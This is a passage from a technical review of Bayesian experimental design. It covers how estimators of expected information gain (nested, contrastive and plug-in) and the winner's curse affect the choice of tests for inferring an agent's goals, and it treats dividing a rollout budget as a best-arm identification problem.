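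In their largest problem, the experimenter chose 400 numbers that determined 20 measurements of an unknown linear relationship. After 15 minutes, the design found with prior contrasts had an EIG between 16.6 and 21.5 nats. Two methods that scored designs one at a time reached at most 9.6 nats. Prior contrastive estimation used ten contrasts during this search, so its score could not exceed $\log 11 = 2.40$ nats. It still found a design whose EIG was more than six times that limit, presumably because better designs scored slightly higher even close to the ceiling. A tester who compares a fixed list of levels by noisy estimates is less likely to detect such small differences.

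The final lower and upper bounds came from adaptive contrasts and learned nested sampling, with 2,500 samples per outcome. The same number of contrasts drawn from the prior would have capped the lower bound at 7.8 nats, so the learned proposal was needed to measure the result.

In a drug-screening problem, the experimenter chose which 100 compounds to test in order to learn how well a computer's predictions matched real binding. The brackets were narrow enough to compare designs precisely.

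| Method for choosing compounds | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive contrasts | 1.0835 | 1.0852 |
| Prior contrasts | 1.0825 | 1.0839 |
| Learned posterior | 1.0780 | 1.0794 |
| Human experts | 1.0191 | 1.0227 |

All three automatic methods clearly beat the experts. The brackets for adaptive and prior contrasts overlap, so it is unclear which is better, and a difference of about 0.001 nats would hardly matter.

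In a problem about dividing an advertising budget among regions, prior contrasts worked well for a few regions but did worse as more regions added more unknowns, because random draws from the prior rarely fitted the simulated sales. Methods with a learned proposal avoided this. In the basket-choice experiment, however, prior and adaptive contrasts performed about equally well over 20 questions to the same simulated agent, and both reduced uncertainty about its utility function faster than the learned marginal. Foster and colleagues suggest that after several answers, another answer changes the beliefs only slightly, so the current beliefs are already a good source of contrasts. The same should hold for a tester who has watched an agent several times and is choosing a further test.

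### Scoring a whole sequence of tests

The contrastive bound extends easily to a series of tests. Let $h$ be the full history of tests and outcomes. If the outcomes are independent once the goal is known, the probability of the history under a goal is a product over the tests:

$$p(h \mid g) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid g,d_t).$$

Replacing $p(y \mid g,d)$ with $p(h \mid g)$ gives the *sequential contrastive bound*. *Deep Adaptive Design* uses it to train a planner, a neural network that takes the history so far and chooses the next experiment. The planner trains in advance on simulated histories and computes no posterior during the experiments.

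Because the score covers the whole series, the planner can choose a weaker first experiment that sets up a better second one. In a small problem with one hidden source on a line and two measurements, the most informative first measurement, taken alone, is in the middle. The trained planner measured somewhat to the left of the middle, then to the right of it, and gained more information in total than the best one-step-at-a-time strategy.

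The published brackets also show that the gap grows with information. In one experiment, a planner chose 20 questions about whether a person would prefer some money now or £100 later. Each bound used 5,000 contrasts, which gives a ceiling of 8.52 nats.

| Strategy | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirby's fixed questions | 1.861 | 1.864 | 0.003 |
| Optimised fixed questions | 2.518 | 2.524 | 0.006 |
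| Frye and colleagues' adaptive rule | 3.500 | 3.513 | 0.013 |
| Badapted, which updates its beliefs after each answer | 4.454 | 4.536 | 0.082 |
| Deep Adaptive Design | 5.021 | 5.123 | 0.102 |

The ranking of the methods is clear even though the gaps between their lower and upper bounds widen. On a harder problem, locating two hidden sources with 30 measurements, the bounds for the trained planner were 10.9 and 12.4 nats, while every other method's upper bound was below 9.1. Because of the ceiling, a lower bound of 10.9 nats needs at least 55,000 contrasts for each history. Computing them doesn't slow down the planner, which chose all 30 measurements in 0.05 seconds. A method that re-optimised after each measurement took about two and a half hours.

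*Deep Adaptive Design* makes assumptions that a tester of agents would have to check first. It assumes that outcomes are independent, which fails if an agent remembers earlier tests, although a tester who can read the agent's policy can multiply action probabilities that depend on those memories. The method also requires computable outcome probabilities and continuous experimental settings, so it can't be applied directly to a list of 200 levels.

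### Changes since 2025

The sequential bound has become a standard evaluation metric. *JADAI* (2025) uses it to evaluate planners and varies the number of contrasts between experiments because of the ceiling. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) trains on the lower bound and uses the nested upper bound to check that the lower bound is tight.

*Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) adapts the bound to problems where only some of the unknowns matter. When testing an agent, the goal matters and the Boltzmann constant $\beta$ may be a nuisance parameter. If each contrast is a pair of a goal and a $\beta$, a test scores higher for revealing how reliably the agent acts, even if it reveals nothing about the agent's goal. The tester should instead average the outcome's probability over $\beta$ for each goal, then compare goals.

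The sharpest criticism of InfoNCE comes from *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025), which argues that it shouldn't count as an estimate of mutual information at all. With a finite batch, InfoNCE measures a different quantity, a Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions produced by the possible positions of the true match. In the guessing game, this is the information about the position $z$. The paper proposes adding rounds in which none of the listed candidates is the true match, and allowing "none of these" as an answer. To answer correctly, the critic must learn the actual ratio $p(y \mid g)/p(y)$, whereas under ordinary InfoNCE it can learn that ratio multiplied by any function of the outcome. The tester then averages the log of the learned ratio over real pairs, and this estimate has no ceiling.

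Ryu and colleagues tested this on numerical data, images and text with between 2 and 10 bits of mutual information. They used a batch size of 64, which limits InfoNCE to 6 bits. In all three settings, their estimate had low variance and followed the true value more closely than the alternatives did. The estimate is no longer a lower bound, though, so an inaccurate critic can make a test look better than it is.

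*Bayesian Experimental Design via Contrastive Diffusions* (Iollo, Heinkelé et al., 2024) avoids the bound during the search by directly estimating how the EIG changes when the settings change slightly. This estimate needs posterior samples for every simulated outcome, so the method draws one set of samples from a distribution that combines all the posteriors and reweights it for each outcome. This is efficient enough to choose which parts of an image to reveal when reconstructing the rest. Because the method finds the direction of improvement without computing the EIG, it is better suited to adjusting a test's settings than to ranking a list of tests.

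### A limit on every lower bound from samples

A cleverer formula can't remove the ceiling altogether. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any rule that turns $N$ sampled pairs into a *distribution-free* lower bound on their mutual information, meaning one that holds with 99% probability whatever distribution the pairs come from. They prove that, for $N \ge 50$, such a rule will almost always return at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats.

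Samples can't rule out a distribution with fewer possible outcomes. Suppose 1,000 rollouts give 1,000 different outcomes. A uniform distribution over 50 million outcomes would produce no repeats 99% of the time, though the true number of possible outcomes may be far larger. The entropy of that uniform distribution is only 17.7 nats, and an outcome can't carry more information than its own entropy. Nobody can therefore guarantee an information gain much more than 17.7 nats from these samples alone.

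The limit tightens to $\ln N$ if the rule is given the joint distribution of goals and outcomes but must estimate from samples how common each outcome is overall. A tester with readable policies and continuous goals is in a similar position. The overall distribution could include a rare component, with weight $1/N$, that makes the outcomes far less distinctive than they look, and $N$ samples would miss it with probability at least $1/4$.

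These limits have almost no effect when the list of goals is short. With $K$ goals, the EIG can't exceed $\ln K$, and a study with at least one rollout per goal already has $N \ge K$. The study with ten goals has 500 rollouts per test, so even the stricter limit is 6.2 nats, while no test could provide more than 2.3 nats.

A rich space of rewards can require far more samples. Suppose a reward function has ten unknown components, and a test would narrow each one to a tenth of its original range. The EIG is then $10\ln 10$, or about 23 nats. Certifying it would take at least 8,200 samples under the looser limit and 10 billion under the stricter one. With 20 components, the figures are about 820 million and $10^{20}$.

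*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes how this affects networks that learn from video by maximising such bounds. Recognising a few objects is often enough to pick the right frame out of a random sample, so the networks tend not to learn the rest. Similarly, a few broad features of a reward function may be enough to distinguish it from random contrasts. A test that also identifies the details would then score almost no higher.

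The general limit applies only to distribution-free bounds. The tester chooses the prior and can compute its density, so the learned posterior bound can exceed that limit. Suppose a learned posterior concentrates on one ten-billionth of the prior's volume, and the true reward function falls inside that region in all of 1,000 new rollouts. With a small share of the prior mixed in to limit the penalty for a miss, the tester can certify nearly 23 nats, although the general limit for 1,000 samples is 18.8. Training such an accurate posterior may be very hard. McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee instead and subtracting two learned entropies, which has the same form as the estimate that learns both the marginal and the likelihood.

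## How bias and noise change the order of the tests

A tester who only wants to pick the best test doesn't need accurate scores. Huan and Marzouk pointed out in 2011 that bias does little harm as long as it preserves the relative values of the designs. Amalanshu and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they compare estimators by the designs each one selects.

None of the biased estimators discussed so far adds the same amount to every test's estimate. *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Shen and Huan, 2026) expresses both the bias and the variance of the nested estimator with constants that depend on the design. A tester therefore has to ask which tests the errors move up or down the ranking.

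### Tests A, B and C under three estimators

The table gives the average estimate for each test, in nats, with five inner samples, five contrasts, or ten rollouts per goal.

| | True EIG | Nested, $M = 5$ | Contrastive, $L = 5$ | Plug-in, $n = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.368 | 0.449 | 0.312 | 0.417 |
| Test B | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.069 | 0.115 |
| Test C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.273 |
| A minus B | 0.286 | 0.350 | 0.243 | 0.302 |
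| B minus C | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.069 | −0.158 |

Nested sampling widens both gaps and the contrastive bound narrows them, but both methods keep the tests in the right order. The plug-in estimate ranks the worthless test C above test B because C has ten possible outcomes and B has two.

More rollouts eventually correct this. To leading order, the average plug-in estimate is $0.082 + 0.29/n$ for test B and $2.25/n$ for test C. The two are equal when

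$$n = \frac{2.25 - 0.29}{0.082} \approx 24.$$

According to the leading-order formula, a tester with fewer than about 24 rollouts per goal would on average prefer C, which reveals nothing, to B. The exact averages cross slightly later, between 28 and 29 rollouts. With the Miller–Madow correction and the true number of outcomes, the averages are already in the right order at $n = 10$, with 0.090 for B and 0.048 for C.

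### When these patterns fail

Nested sampling widens the gaps between tests only if its bias constant $X$ is larger for better tests. This is almost guaranteed when there are two equally likely goals. Suppose an outcome's probability is $1+\delta$ times its overall probability under one goal and $1-\delta$ times under the other. That outcome then contributes $\delta^2$ to $X$ and between $\delta^2/2$ and $\delta^2\ln 2$ to the EIG, both weighted by its overall probability. $X$ is therefore always between 1.44 and 2 times the EIG.

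To leading order, nested sampling thus multiplies every EIG by a factor between $1 + 0.72/M$ and $1 + 1/M$. With five inner samples, its bias can reverse the order of two tests only if their true EIGs are within about 5% of each other. The same argument gives about 7% for the contrastive bound with five contrasts.

When there are many goals, a test with a modest EIG can have a large $X$. Suppose 100 goals are equally likely. One test always reveals which half of the list contains the agent's goal, so it has an EIG of 0.693 nats and an $X$ of 1. Another test reveals the exact goal in 20% of runs and nothing in the rest, so it has an EIG of 0.921 nats and an $X$ of 19.8.

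With five contrasts, the contrastive bound averages 0.599 nats for the halving test and 0.351 for the occasionally revealing one, so the worse test ranks first. It stays first until the tester uses about 37 contrasts.

Nested sampling makes the opposite mistake. If the second test reveals the goal in only 10% of runs, its EIG falls to 0.461 nats and the halving test is better. But with 100 outer and 50 inner samples, the estimate for the revealing test is infinite more than 99% of the time, because at least one revealing outcome has no matching goal in its inner loop. (Summing over the list would avoid both errors, but a continuous space of rewards can produce the same pattern without a list to sum over.)

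The plug-in pattern depends on comparing tests with different numbers of outcomes. If every test records the same yes-or-no summary and there are two equally likely goals, the leading bias is between $0.25/n$ and $0.5/n$, unless a goal makes one answer certain. With $n = 50$ rollouts per goal, the biases of two tests differ by at most 0.005 nats, which rarely matters. The pattern also disappears when no two rollouts match, because every test then scores $\log K$.

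### Whether an exaggerated gap helps

The bias of nested sampling might be useful if it usually exaggerates the differences between tests. In *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026) argue that this bias is useful. They study the version that shares one set of samples between the outer and inner loops. They compare leaving the generating sample out of the inner average, which gives the nested estimator's bias, with including it, which gives the contrastive bound's bias.

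They measured the bias on a problem with 100 unknown parameters and ten designs, whose exact EIGs range from 0.54 to 8.49 nats, averaging 10,000 repeats of each estimator. With the generating sample left out, the bias was always positive and grew more than proportionally with the true EIG, so the estimates exaggerated the differences between designs. With the sample left in, the bias was always negative and was largest for the best designs, so the estimates understated those differences.

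They then counted how often each version picked the best design in 1,000 runs. The top two designs in this problem have EIGs of 8.49 and 8.08 nats, so the choice is fairly hard. The version that left the sample out needed fewer simulations to reach a given success rate than the version that kept it in. A version that also averaged over 100 noise draws per simulation picked the best design in every run with about a tenth as many simulations as the version that kept the sample in.

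The advantage of leaving the sample out depended on *common random numbers*, which means using the same sampled parameters for every design so that an unlucky draw affects them all alike. With common random numbers, leaving the sample out was better both in a problem about when to take blood samples and in a model of a ventilated lung. Without them, leaving it in did slightly better in the blood-sampling problem, which Dinkel and colleagues suggest was due to its lower variance, and the versions performed about equally well in the lung model.

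Their last example, about stretching and bending a metal specimen, is weaker evidence because the true EIGs are unknown and the reference values are estimates from 1,000 samples. The top design scores 6.66 nats with the generating sample left in and 26.2 with it left out. The first score can't exceed $\ln 1000$, or 6.91 nats, so it is nearly at its ceiling, and much of the second may be bias. Both versions of the estimator rank the same design first but disagree about which comes second. Nearly every run picks that top design, which shows that the choice is repeatable but not that the design is the best one.

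A wider gap helps only if the noise doesn't grow just as much. We can check this exactly for tests A and B. The table shows how many simulated outcomes per test would reduce the chance of ranking B above A to 5%, assuming the average of many scores is normally distributed.

| Score | Average gap (nats) | Standard deviation of the difference, one outcome per test | Outcomes needed per test |
|---|---|---|---|
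| Exact log ratio | 0.286 | 0.765 | 20 |
| Nested, $M = 5$ | 0.350 | 0.901 | 18 |
| Contrastive, $L = 5$ | 0.243 | 0.737 | 25 |

The nested estimator does slightly better than the exact log ratio and clearly better than the contrastive bound, so Dinkel and colleagues' argument holds here.

However, Zheng, Hayden and colleagues warned in *Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design with Variable Cost Structure* (2020) against ranking experiments by any one-sided bound. A bound's value is the true EIG plus or minus a gap, so the ranking may reflect differences in the gap rather than in EIG. An experiment can rank first on a lower bound because its bound is unusually tight, or on an upper bound because its bound is unusually loose. They point out that the chosen experiment may then be arbitrarily bad compared with the best one.

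They tested this on networks of 50 hidden variables with 100 candidate measurements, where they could compute every EIG exactly. In "scarce" problems, most of the measurements were nearly useless. In "broad" problems, the EIGs were widely spread, and in "abundant" problems, most of the measurements were highly informative. They compared the same left-in and left-out bounds that Dinkel and colleagues used as estimators, but here the left-in bound chose better measurements. The left-out bound did particularly badly in abundant problems with a small budget. In scarce problems, a loose left-in bound was enough to find a good measurement, so most of a large budget was wasted.

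Common random numbers alone can't explain the disagreement, because Zheng and colleagues also reused the sampled hidden variables for every measurement. A likelier reason is the number of measurements that are nearly as good as the best one. Dinkel and colleagues chose among 4 to 15 designs, while an abundant problem has dozens of measurements near the top. With that many, the measurement with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated by chance. The left-out estimator is more prone to this error because a single poorly matched outcome can raise its estimate a lot.

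### The winner's curse

Suppose 200 tests are equally good and the tester has an unbiased estimate for each, with a standard error of 0.05 nats. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 200 is not. The expected maximum of $J$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, $\kappa_J$, is about 2.75 for $J = 200$. The top score therefore overstates the EIG by

$$0.05 \times 2.75 \approx 0.14 \text{ nats}$$

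on average. If all 200 tests were worthless, the apparent winner would typically score well above test B's true EIG.

This is the *winner's curse*. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains it with Jensen's inequality, which also explains the bias in nested sampling. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the averages. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which covers choosing among proposed changes to an AI system, credits the general result, the "optimizer's curse", to Smith and Winkler (2006).

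When the tests really do differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true EIGs across tests and $\sigma$ the standard error of each estimate. If both are roughly normal, the winner's expected overstatement is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\kappa_J.$$

With $\tau = \sigma = 0.05$ and 200 tests, the top-ranked test scores about 0.19 nats above the average test, and half of that lead comes from noise.

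If every estimate is equally noisy, correcting for luck shrinks all the scores towards their average by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change which test ranks first. Suppose the average EIG is 0.20 nats and $\tau$ is 0.05. One test scores 0.40 with a standard error of 0.10, and another scores 0.35 with a standard error of 0.02. Shrinkage lowers the first estimate to about 0.24 nats and the second to about 0.33, so the tester should run the second test.

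Estimating the winner's EIG from fresh rollouts avoids selection bias, though not the estimator's own bias. These rollouts can't improve the choice, which has already been made, and setting them aside in advance leaves fewer for choosing. *Valuing Winners* therefore separates reporting how good the winner is, which requires a correction, from picking a good option. A tester who only wants to pick does well to use all the data for that.

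### The chance of choosing the wrong test

Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between two tests, $b_1$ and $b_2$ the biases of their estimates, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the standard errors, where test 1 is the better one. If the estimates are independent and roughly normal, the chance that test 2 comes out ahead is

$$P(\text{swap}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta + b_1 - b_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

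where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Bias changes the numerator and noise changes the denominator.

With the plug-in estimate and 50 rollouts per goal, the average gap between tests A and B is 0.289 nats and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.077, so their order is swapped about once in 12,000 comparisons. Fifty rollouts are also enough to put B ahead of C on average, but the gap is only 0.040 nats and the standard deviation is 0.044, so C, the worthless test, still ranks above B about 19% of the time.

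Using common random numbers for two estimates reduces the variance of their difference. If the estimates have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance falls by $2\rho s_1 s_2$. With standard errors of 0.05 and a gap of 0.05 nats, a correlation of 0.8 would cut the chance of ranking the two tests in the wrong order from 24% to 6%. Shen and Huan reuse both the sampled parameters and the measurement noise across designs, and found that this made the estimated scores vary much more smoothly from one design to the next. It also shifted the values slightly, but the shift shrank as they added samples. The correlation is probably lower for agents, since two rollouts with the same goal and random seed have little in common when they take place in different levels.

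With more than two tests, the best one has to beat every rival at once. Zheng, Pacheco and Fisher (2018), in *A Robust Approach to Sequential Information Theoretic Planning*, give the probability for $J$ tests with independent, normal estimates:

$$P(\text{best chosen}) \approx \int \mathcal{N}(x;\, I_1, s_1^2)\prod_{j=2}^{J}\Phi\left(\frac{x - I_j}{s_j}\right)dx.$$

$I_j$ is the true EIG of test $j$, test 1 has the highest true EIG, and $x$ ranges over the possible values of test 1's estimate. The product is the probability that every other test's estimate is below $x$.

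Suppose one test is better than all the others by 0.10 nats and every estimate has a standard error of 0.05 nats. If there is only one other test, the best test ranks first 92% of the time. If there are 199 others, all equally good, it ranks first only about 25% of the time, because at least one of them usually gets a higher estimate by chance. Four times as many rollouts would halve the standard errors and raise the 25% to about 88%.

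### Rare, very large scores

These probabilities rely on the averages being close to normally distributed. Nested estimates often aren't, because of outliers like the 20-step path that could add 92 nats.

Suppose in one test only goal 1 of ten equally likely goals leads to that path, and the other nine share a single policy that almost never takes it. This test's EIG is 0.325 nats. A second test always reveals which of two groups of five contains the goal, so its EIG is 0.693 nats. The tester scores both tests with 100 outer and 50 inner samples.

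In a typical batch, the gap of 0.37 nats is about five standard errors, so the normal formula gives a chance of a swap below one in a million. The actual chance is about 5%, because in about 5% of batches at least one rollout from goal 1 has no copy of goal 1 among its inner samples. Such a rollout scores 92 nats and raises the average of 100 scores by about 0.92, which puts the worse test first. The other 95% of batches contain no such rollout, so a standard error calculated from one of them is far too small.

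Zheng, Pacheco and Fisher replace the ordinary average with a robust one that Olivier Catoni published in 2012. Given scores $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, the robust average $\hat\theta$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi\big(\alpha(\theta_i-\hat\theta)\big)=0, \qquad \psi(x)=\begin{cases}\log(1+x+x^2/2) & x\ge 0\\ -\log(1-x+x^2/2) & x<0.\end{cases}$$

Near zero, $\psi(x)$ is close to $x$, so ordinary scores count as they would in a normal average. For large $x$, $\psi(x)$ grows only logarithmically, which limits the effect of an extreme score. The constant $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{2/(N\sigma^2)}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores. The inner loop uses the same kind of average.

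Their guarantee takes the form of an interval. With probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$, the estimate's error is between $b-c$ and $b+c$, where $b$ is the bias. For large $N$, the half-width $c$ is

$$c_{\text{robust}} \approx \left(1+\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2N}}, \qquad c_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2N}}.$$

With 100 scores and 98% confidence, $c$ is about $0.4\sigma$ for the robust average and $0.7\sigma$ for the plain one. At 99.8% confidence, $c$ is about $0.6\sigma$ and $2.2\sigma$, respectively. At 80% confidence, the plain average has the slightly tighter guarantee. The robust average therefore mainly protects against rare, large errors. This protection matters more when the tester compares 200 tests, because any one of them could have an extreme score.

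The guarantee does not remove the bias. Its interval is centred on $b$ instead of zero, and with nested sampling $b$ is positive for both kinds of average. The robust average can also still rank the tests wrongly. In the ten-goal example, with $\alpha$ set from the true variance, one freak score raises the robust average by about 0.50 nats instead of 0.92, which is still more than the 0.37 needed to put the worse test first.

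Zheng, Pacheco and Fisher compared the two averages on networks of 30 hidden variables, using one or the other to choose among 15 possible measurements at each of 25 steps. With 50 samples per estimate, the measurements chosen with the robust average yielded more information in the median run, and by the last step the middle halves of the two sets of results barely overlapped. The scores in this problem have light tails, so the benefit might be larger for agents with long trajectories and nearly deterministic policies.

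### The information lost

Some ranking errors lose much more information than others. At ten rollouts per goal, the plug-in estimate ranks the three tests A, C, B on average. A tester who runs only the top-ranked test still runs A and loses nothing. If A isn't available, the same error makes the tester run C instead of B and lose all 0.082 nats that B would have provided.

A better measure of error is therefore the *lost information*, which is the EIG of the best test minus that of the chosen one. Decision theorists call this regret. Amalanshu and colleagues report it alongside Kendall's tau, which measures how many pairs of tests are in the right order. Tau counts every swapped pair equally, even when both tests rank too low to be run.

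Lost information depends only on the tests' true values. In the example of 200 equally good tests, the top score is 0.14 nats too high, but no information is lost, whichever test is chosen.

When two tests are ranked by their estimated information gain, the expected loss from choosing the higher-ranked one is the difference between their true expected information gains multiplied by the probability that the estimates reverse their order. The values in the table are for unbiased, independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.05 nats.

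| True gap (nats) | Chance of a swap | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 24% | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 0.2% | 0.0005 |

The loss is small when the tests are nearly equal, because choosing the worse one makes little difference, and when they are far apart, because the estimates rarely swap their order. Zheng, Pacheco and Fisher describe the same pattern and conclude that better estimates help mainly when the differences are moderate. With two tests, the expected loss is at most about 0.17 times the standard deviation of the difference, which is 0.012 nats here.

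The expected loss is much larger when the best test has many rivals. If it is 0.10 nats better than each of 199 equal rivals, the 75% chance of choosing a rival gives an expected loss of about 0.075 nats, more than nine times the loss with one rival. Bias can also push the expected loss above the limit of 0.17 standard deviations, because a biased estimator can rank the worse test higher every time.

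A tester doesn't know the true EIGs, but can use bounds on them to calculate an upper limit on the loss. Zheng, Hayden and colleagues subtract the chosen test's lower bound from the highest upper bound among the other tests. If the bounds hold, the loss can't exceed this difference. With the averages in the first table, choosing A over B gives $0.099 - 0.312$, which is negative, so A must be the better test. In practice, the tester has to allow for noise in both bounds.

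The loss also depends on how many tests the tester will run. In a second experiment, Zheng, Pacheco and Fisher tried to find which of ten genes regulate one another by simulating the removal of one gene at a time. Removing gene 6 first was about twice as useful as any other first step, and their method always chose it. An earlier method by Cho and colleagues, which used plain averages, usually started with gene 1, 4 or 9 and often left gene 6 until the fourth step. Its estimate of the network was clearly worse in the early steps. After 20 steps, both methods and random choice did about equally well. A tester who can watch an agent only once or twice has too few tests to make up for a bad first choice.

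Lost information is still an average over outcomes, and a single run may differ widely from it. With 100 goals, the test that reveals the goal in 20% of runs has a higher EIG than the halving test, but it provides no information in the other 80%, whereas the halving test always provides 0.693 nats. Shen and Huan found a similar conflict in a simulated experiment with two good settings, where the one with the slightly higher EIG had a much larger spread in information gain. They propose subtracting a penalty from the EIG, equal to $\lambda$ times the variance of the information gain. In the example with 100 goals, any $\lambda$ above about 0.07 would favour the halving test. They leave the choice of $\lambda$ to the experimenter because it is a preference about risk.

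## Dividing a rollout budget among tests

The earlier examples gave every test the same number of rollouts. This wastes rollouts when a tester only wants to find the best test, because only the few tests near the top need precise scores. In the study of 10 goals and 200 tests, dividing 100,000 rollouts equally gives 50 to each pairing of a goal with a test. Suppose the tester instead starts with 10 for each pairing, keeps the 20 highest-scoring tests and spends the remaining 80,000 rollouts on those. Each test kept then has 410 rollouts per goal, and the standard error of its score is about a third of what equal shares would give. However, a noisy or biased first pass can eliminate the best test.

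### Best-arm identification

Statisticians call this problem *best-arm identification*, after the arms of slot machines. A player can pull any of several arms, each pull gives a random payoff, and the goal is to find the arm with the highest average payoff. Here an arm is a test, and a pull is a simulated rollout and its score. In the *fixed-budget* version, the player has a set number of pulls and tries to maximise the chance of picking the best arm. In the *fixed-confidence* version, the player sets an acceptable chance of error and tries to stay within that limit using as few pulls as possible, which requires a *stopping rule*.

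If the arms are independent, the number of pulls needed to rule out an arm is proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the payoffs and $\Delta$ is the gap to the best arm. Ruling out a test that trails the best by 0.4 nats therefore takes a sixteenth as many rollouts as ruling out one that trails by 0.1.

Near-ties are expensive for any method. Poiani, Degenne and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification*, prove a lower limit on the cost. For two arms with normally distributed payoffs and an allowed error probability $\delta$, it works out at an average of

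$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

pulls in total. With a variance of 0.3 and a 5% chance of error, that is about 510 rollouts for a gap of 0.1 nats and 51,000 for a gap of 0.01. Choosing the wrong test in the second case would lose only 0.01 nats, so a sensible stopping rule accepts a test that is nearly the best.

### Biased scores

Best-arm methods usually assume that an arm's average payoff converges to the value the player cares about. This assumption fails for a nested estimate of EIG with a fixed number of inner samples, which converges to a value other than the true EIG.

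Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, study a version that allows such errors. They wanted to stop training unpromising machine learning models early, when a model's current error only roughly predicts its final error. They assume that each arm's readings eventually settle on a final value, but allow them to be biased before then. Two arms are certain to be ranked correctly once each reading differs from its final value by less than half the true gap between the arms. For tests A and B, half the gap is 0.143 nats. The nested bias for test A is 0.255 nats with two inner samples, which is too large, and 0.081 nats with five, which is small enough if there is no noise.

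The method they recommend is *successive halving*:

1. Divide the budget equally among $\lceil \log_2 J \rceil$ rounds, where $J$ is the number of tests.
2. In each round, share that round's budget equally among the surviving tests.
3. Drop the worse half and repeat until one test is left.

With 200 tests and 100,000 rollouts, each of the eight rounds gets 12,500 rollouts. Each test gets 62 in the first round, and the last three survivors finish with about 8,200 each, compared with 500 if the budget were split equally. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's model-tuning experiments, the method typically reached accuracy similar to the baselines' about ten times faster.

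Successive halving doesn't need an estimate of how fast the errors shrink, but without one it can't confirm that its answer is right. As Jamieson and Talwalkar point out, an arm that looks bad might still be converging slowly towards the best value. The early rounds also use the least reliable scores. With plug-in estimates from ten rollouts per goal in the first round, test C would usually survive ahead of test B.

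A known limit on the bias solves the first of these problems. Poiani and colleagues assume that the player can choose among readings of each arm that use more or less of the budget, and knows the largest possible bias of each kind. For two arms, they prove that it is almost always best to use a single kind of reading for each arm. Without such a limit, past data can be hard to use. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) proves an impossibility result for adaptive methods that combine new samples with older, possibly biased ones without knowing how large the bias could be. A tester would face this problem when reusing scores from a cruder simulator. For EIG, the left-in and left-out bounds can replace a known limit, because the true value lies between their averages.

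### Shared costs

Ordinary best-arm methods also count the computation for each pull separately, but in EIG estimation the same sampled goal can be used for every test. The policy for that goal can also be reused if it is a network that can play many levels.

Suppose training a policy for a new goal takes as much computation as 100 rollouts. Scoring that goal on one test then costs 101 units, and scoring it on 20 tests costs 120, or 6 per test. Concentrating on a single leading test would save very little. If the policy is almost free, however, 20 tests cost 20 times as much as one, and the tester should be much more selective. (In a gridworld where each test changes the layout, the tester has to recompute $Q_g$ for every pairing, so only the work of sampling the goal is shared.)

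### Simulating where the score might be highest

Bajgar and colleagues introduced an adaptive method in 2024 for choosing the square from which a human should start the next demonstration. They treat the log ratio from each simulated trajectory as a noisy reading of the EIG of its starting square $s$. The readings have mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\epsilon_s$, and $\mu_s$ has a normal prior with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The method then works as follows:

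1. Simulate a few trajectories from every square.
2. Update the estimate for each square. After $n_s$ trajectories with average score $\bar e_s$, the estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\mu_s = \hat\sigma_s^2\left(\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{n_s \bar e_s}{\epsilon_s^2}\right), \qquad \hat\sigma_s^2 = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{n_s}{\epsilon_s^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

3. Simulate the next trajectory from the square with the highest *upper confidence bound*, $\hat\mu_s + 3\hat\sigma_s$.
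4. Repeat the last two steps until the budget runs out.

A square can have a high upper confidence bound because its estimate is high or uncertain. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and the prior is very broad. A square that averages 0.40 over 40 trajectories has a bound of 0.64, while one that averages 0.30 over four has a bound of 1.05, so the second square gets the next trajectory.

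Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on the 6×6 board with the jail and on a 7×7 board with a random reward in each square. They compared it with plain nested sampling and with three simpler ways to choose a starting square: at random, by the entropy of the $Q$ values, and by the entropy of the predicted actions. They also tried asking for single actions instead of whole trajectories.

Both EIG methods left less uncertainty about the rewards than the simpler methods and produced better apprentice policies. Choosing by the entropy of the $Q$ values beat random choice at first on the 6×6 board, but later did worse because it kept returning to squares whose uncertainty no demonstration could remove. On the 7×7 board it was no better than random. A whole trajectory was more useful than a single action, but the same number of actions from separately chosen squares was more useful still.

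On the 7×7 board, plain nested sampling needed about twice the budget to match the adaptive method. The adaptive method might save more on larger boards. In an initial check, Bajgar and colleagues let a quarter of the budget grow with the number of squares and the rest with the board's side length. This tended to work as well as letting the whole budget grow with the number of squares.

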